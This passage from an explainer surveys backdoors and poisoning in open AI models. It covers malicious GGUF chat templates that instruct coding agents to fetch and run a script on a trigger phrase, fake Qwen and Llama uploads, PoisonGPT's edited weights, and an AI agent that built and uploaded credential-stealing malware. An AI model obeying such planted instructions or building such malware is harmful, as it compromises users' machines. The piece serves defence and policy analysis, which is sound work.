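A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents, which a user can recompute to check whether the file has changed. As Tanveer notes, its usefulness depends on where the user gets it, since an attacker who uploads a malicious model can publish a matching checksum beside it. A digital signature also gives evidence of origin, because it shows that the holder of a particular key signed that exact file. Checking the signature would let a user detect a backdoored copy of a well-known developer's model that someone passed off as the original.

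A provenance record for a model can list its base model, its training datasets and any later processing. An auditor can use the record to see which base model to compare the model with. If someone later discovers poison in a dataset, companies can also use it to help identify which of their models might contain the backdoor.

Neither a model's signature nor a record of its training data shows how the model behaves. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned data will still sign the result, and a dishonest supplier can leave the poisoned examples out of the record. The signature also stops applying once a user quantizes the model or merges it with another.

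## Have such attacks happened outside research?

Attackers have put malicious models on public sites, but as of December 2026 nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate, malicious backdoor in the weights of a widely used model. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026) reports the same about major Chinese models, citing the news site Rest of World.

News stories about "backdoored" or "poisoned" AI can refer to four different things:

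| What the attacker does | Where the harmful part is | Known cases outside research |
|---|---|---|
| Adds malicious code to a model's files | Beside the weights | Several |
| Uses a trusted publisher's name or account | Anywhere in the files | Several with false names |
| Publishes web text to influence models | In training data or search results | Yes, but without a trigger |
| Plants a backdoor | In the weights | None confirmed in a widely used model |

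Two standard classifications group these attacks differently. For generative models, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues treats data poisoning and model poisoning as two kinds of supply-chain attack. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, separates supply-chain risks from poisoning in its 2025 list for language models. Its "Supply Chain" entry covers tampered models and adapters from outside suppliers, and its "Data and Model Poisoning" entry covers behaviour that an attacker plants through training data or weights. A downloaded model with a backdoor fits both entries.

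### Malicious code in model files

People who run models on their own computers often download them as GGUF files. These files contain the model's weights and a chat template, a small script that formats each prompt before the model reads it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious repositories, which users had downloaded 2,428 times.

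ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains how five poisoned models worked. In two of them, the attacker had added a Windows remote-control program after the end of the weights, where the software that runs the model does not read it. On 26 November, the attacker changed their templates so that the models began every reply with a command to unpack and start the program. The templates of the other three models contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed a certain common phrase.

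Those three models have a trigger and a target behaviour, so from the outside they could look just like a backdoored agent. But the instruction is in the template, where a user can read it, and replacing the template with the original developer's would remove it. Reading or replacing the template would not help against a backdoor in the weights.

The number of victims is unknown. The two models with the Windows program account for 1,946 of the downloads, but copies from before 26 November don't have the altered template. With later copies, a person or an agent still had to run the command. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). An identical copy of one file was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing service, where it had 173 downloads.

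The attackers advertised all five models as "uncensored", meaning that somebody had removed their safety training. People who want such a model usually have to trust a stranger. Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with "uncensored" or similar tags in July 2026, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

Malicious files had been appearing on Hugging Face well before this. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models there that ran an attacker's code when a user loaded them. The site's own scanner hadn't flagged either model.

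### Fake models under familiar names

In October 2026, Antipov reported many fake copies of Alibaba's Qwen2 on Hugging Face (*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). One of the most popular contained no neural network, and people who ran it were mining cryptocurrency for the attacker.

A month later, the security company JFrog found a supposed version of Meta's Llama whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent had built and uploaded it. The program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published the agent's credentials. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had stolen anything from a real victim.

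In both cases, a familiar name attracted users and ordinary malicious code did the harm. Taking over a real publisher's account, or the hub itself, would be more dangerous because the attacker could replace files that people already trust. Stokel-Walker mentions that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026, but the break-in alone isn't evidence that anyone altered a model.

In July 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated an attack called PoisonGPT. The company edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. It then uploaded the edited model under a name that left one letter out of "EleutherAI". The edited model's accuracy on a benchmark was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's.

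PoisonGPT showed that a stranger could publish a model with altered weights under a name that looked familiar. It isn't quite a backdoor, because it has no separate trigger and anyone who asks the question gets the false answer.

### Web text written for models

The best-known case of web text that may be aimed at models is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republishes pro-Russian articles in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Academic researchers later found a much lower rate, and thought the chatbots were mostly citing these sites on subjects that few better sources covered.

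Many chatbots search the web while answering, so a false claim in a reply may have come from a search rather than from training. The articles also have no known trigger. They may spread propaganda through chatbots, but they aren't evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor this way.

In testimony to a US congressional commission on China, Staheli (2026) described a hypothetical attack in which someone publishes blog and forum posts that link a particular term to a false definition. The experiments on pre-training suggest that such an attack is feasible.

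### Suspicious behaviour that nobody has traced to an attacker

Individuals and small companies have built working backdoors to show that it can be done. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a weekend project in early 2025 to train "BadSeek", a coding model that inserts security holes into some of the code it writes. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a similar exercise. These demonstrations suggest that attackers have the skill to build backdoors too.

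The findings closest to a real case concern Chinese coding models. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek models tended to write flawed code when the prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) suggests in its headline that this may be deliberate.

The US defence contractor Booz Allen (2026) ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, with prompts that presented the user as working for different countries. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write hackable code when the user was presented as a US defence contractor.

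A backdoor could produce this pattern, with the user's nationality as the trigger and insecure code as the target behaviour. But the effect is small compared with that of most planted backdoors. If 19% is a relative increase, and 40 of every 100 programs written for a Chinese customer were vulnerable, then about 48 of every 100 written for an American customer would be vulnerable. An attacker might choose a weak effect to avoid discovery. The pattern could also be a side effect of training the model to avoid or disapprove of certain subjects, which affects how carefully it writes code on those subjects.

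More trials could establish that the difference is real, but not that somebody intended it. To establish intent, investigators would need evidence about how the model was trained, such as poisoned examples found in the training data or leaked by the model.

Governments also use the word "backdoor" for ordinary software. People's Daily Online's *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026, China's national vulnerability database warned of backdoor vulnerabilities in Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic. The warning was about the tool, not the weights of the model it uses.

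### Why is the lack of reports weak evidence?

How reassuring the silence is depends on how likely it is that somebody would have found a backdoor and announced it. Let $p$ be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that at least one widely used model has a malicious backdoor, and $d$ the probability that the public would know by now if one did. Without any reports, the probability becomes

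$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 10%. The lack of reports lowers the probability to about 1% if $d$ is 90%, but only to about 8% if $d$ is 20%.

Nobody knows $d$, but it is probably low. Benchmarks don't include the trigger, scanners are new and cover only some kinds of backdoor, and outsiders can't examine the weights of a model behind an API. Insecure code from a backdoored model looks like an ordinary mistake. An attacker could save the trigger for a few valuable targets. A company whose password file leaks may blame prompt injection or a careless employee. Some discoveries may stay secret for commercial or security reasons.

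The scan of Hugging Face does little to change this, since the harmful parts it found were in templates and after the end of the weights. A clean result from such a scan doesn't show whether the weights contain a backdoor.

Malicious backdoors may also really be rare. The attackers in the 2026 cases wanted to steal credentials, mine cryptocurrency or control computers, and they could try any of these without training a model. A backdoor in the weights makes more sense for an attacker who wants to stay hidden for a long time or to reach users of other products built on the same model.

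### How many people could an attack reach?

A fake model reaches only the people who download it, at most a few thousand in the GGUF case. A developer whose model others build on can reach far more. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) reports over 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by March 2026. A backdoor in one Qwen model wouldn't reach all of these, because they come from many different releases and further training weakens some backdoors.

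Poisoned web text could in principle reach even more people, since many developers train on the same public archive of web pages. But an attacker who plants it has the least control over what the models learn.

Users often can't tell which model a product is built on. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned that Cursor's Composer 2 started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 only after an independent developer worked it out. If somebody found a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, Cursor's customers wouldn't realise it might affect them unless they knew about the connection.

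Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on US servers, and one of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Its input comes from the public, so an attacker who had planted a backdoor in the original model could pose as a guest and send the trigger. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families on a significant scale. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing one that is part of a larger system could take up to six months.

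### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

The figures for Airbnb and DoorDash come from a November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China. The chairmen compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. That equipment spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that models are harder to trace because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also warn that a model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss.

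The backdoor experiments support that last point in general, but the chairmen's known evidence is about other problems. Bot Mutiny's account, which draws on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, lists two main security findings. The first is that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt touches on politically sensitive subjects. The second is that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu can build complete cyberattacks, and that removing most of its refusals cost about $4,400. This second danger comes from people openly misusing the model, not from a hidden trigger.

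Neither Bot Mutiny nor *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) mentions a planted backdoor among the chairmen's findings. The report has a classified annex, so the public can't judge all of the evidence.

The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other components in a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi K2.5 from the start. The list would be useful whichever country a poisoned model came from.

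Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, defended open models, arguing that "open-source models that are excellent should be used" (reported in Just Security, 2026). Nvidia has a commercial interest in their use, since it sells the chips that run them and has moved to buy Hugging Face.

The China specialist Samm Sacks argues in Semafor that the risk depends on who owns and operates the server. This is a good response to the fear that a model will send users' data to China, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the committees themselves accept that US hosting greatly reduces that risk. But the argument doesn't address backdoors, which work on any server.

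Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* argues that Qwen and DeepSeek pose the same technical problems as the American models Llama and Gemma, and that users should check the exact file they run. The cases on Hugging Face support this, since a ban on Chinese developers would not stop a stranger from uploading a fake Llama. But the original suppliers may still differ in their motives and in how much pressure their governments can put on them. The chairmen's case rests more on this difference in trust than on any known backdoor.

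Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting any model onto the market, wherever it comes from, if it passes safety tests. Such tests could catch dangerous abilities that a model shows openly, but a backdoored model could pass them all.

A ban could also push some companies towards closed services, whose weights they can't scan or compare with a trusted base model. The chairmen's proposal for an American programme to build open-weight models would avoid that problem. Companies would still need to check the models, because even an honest American developer can train on poisoned data without knowing it.
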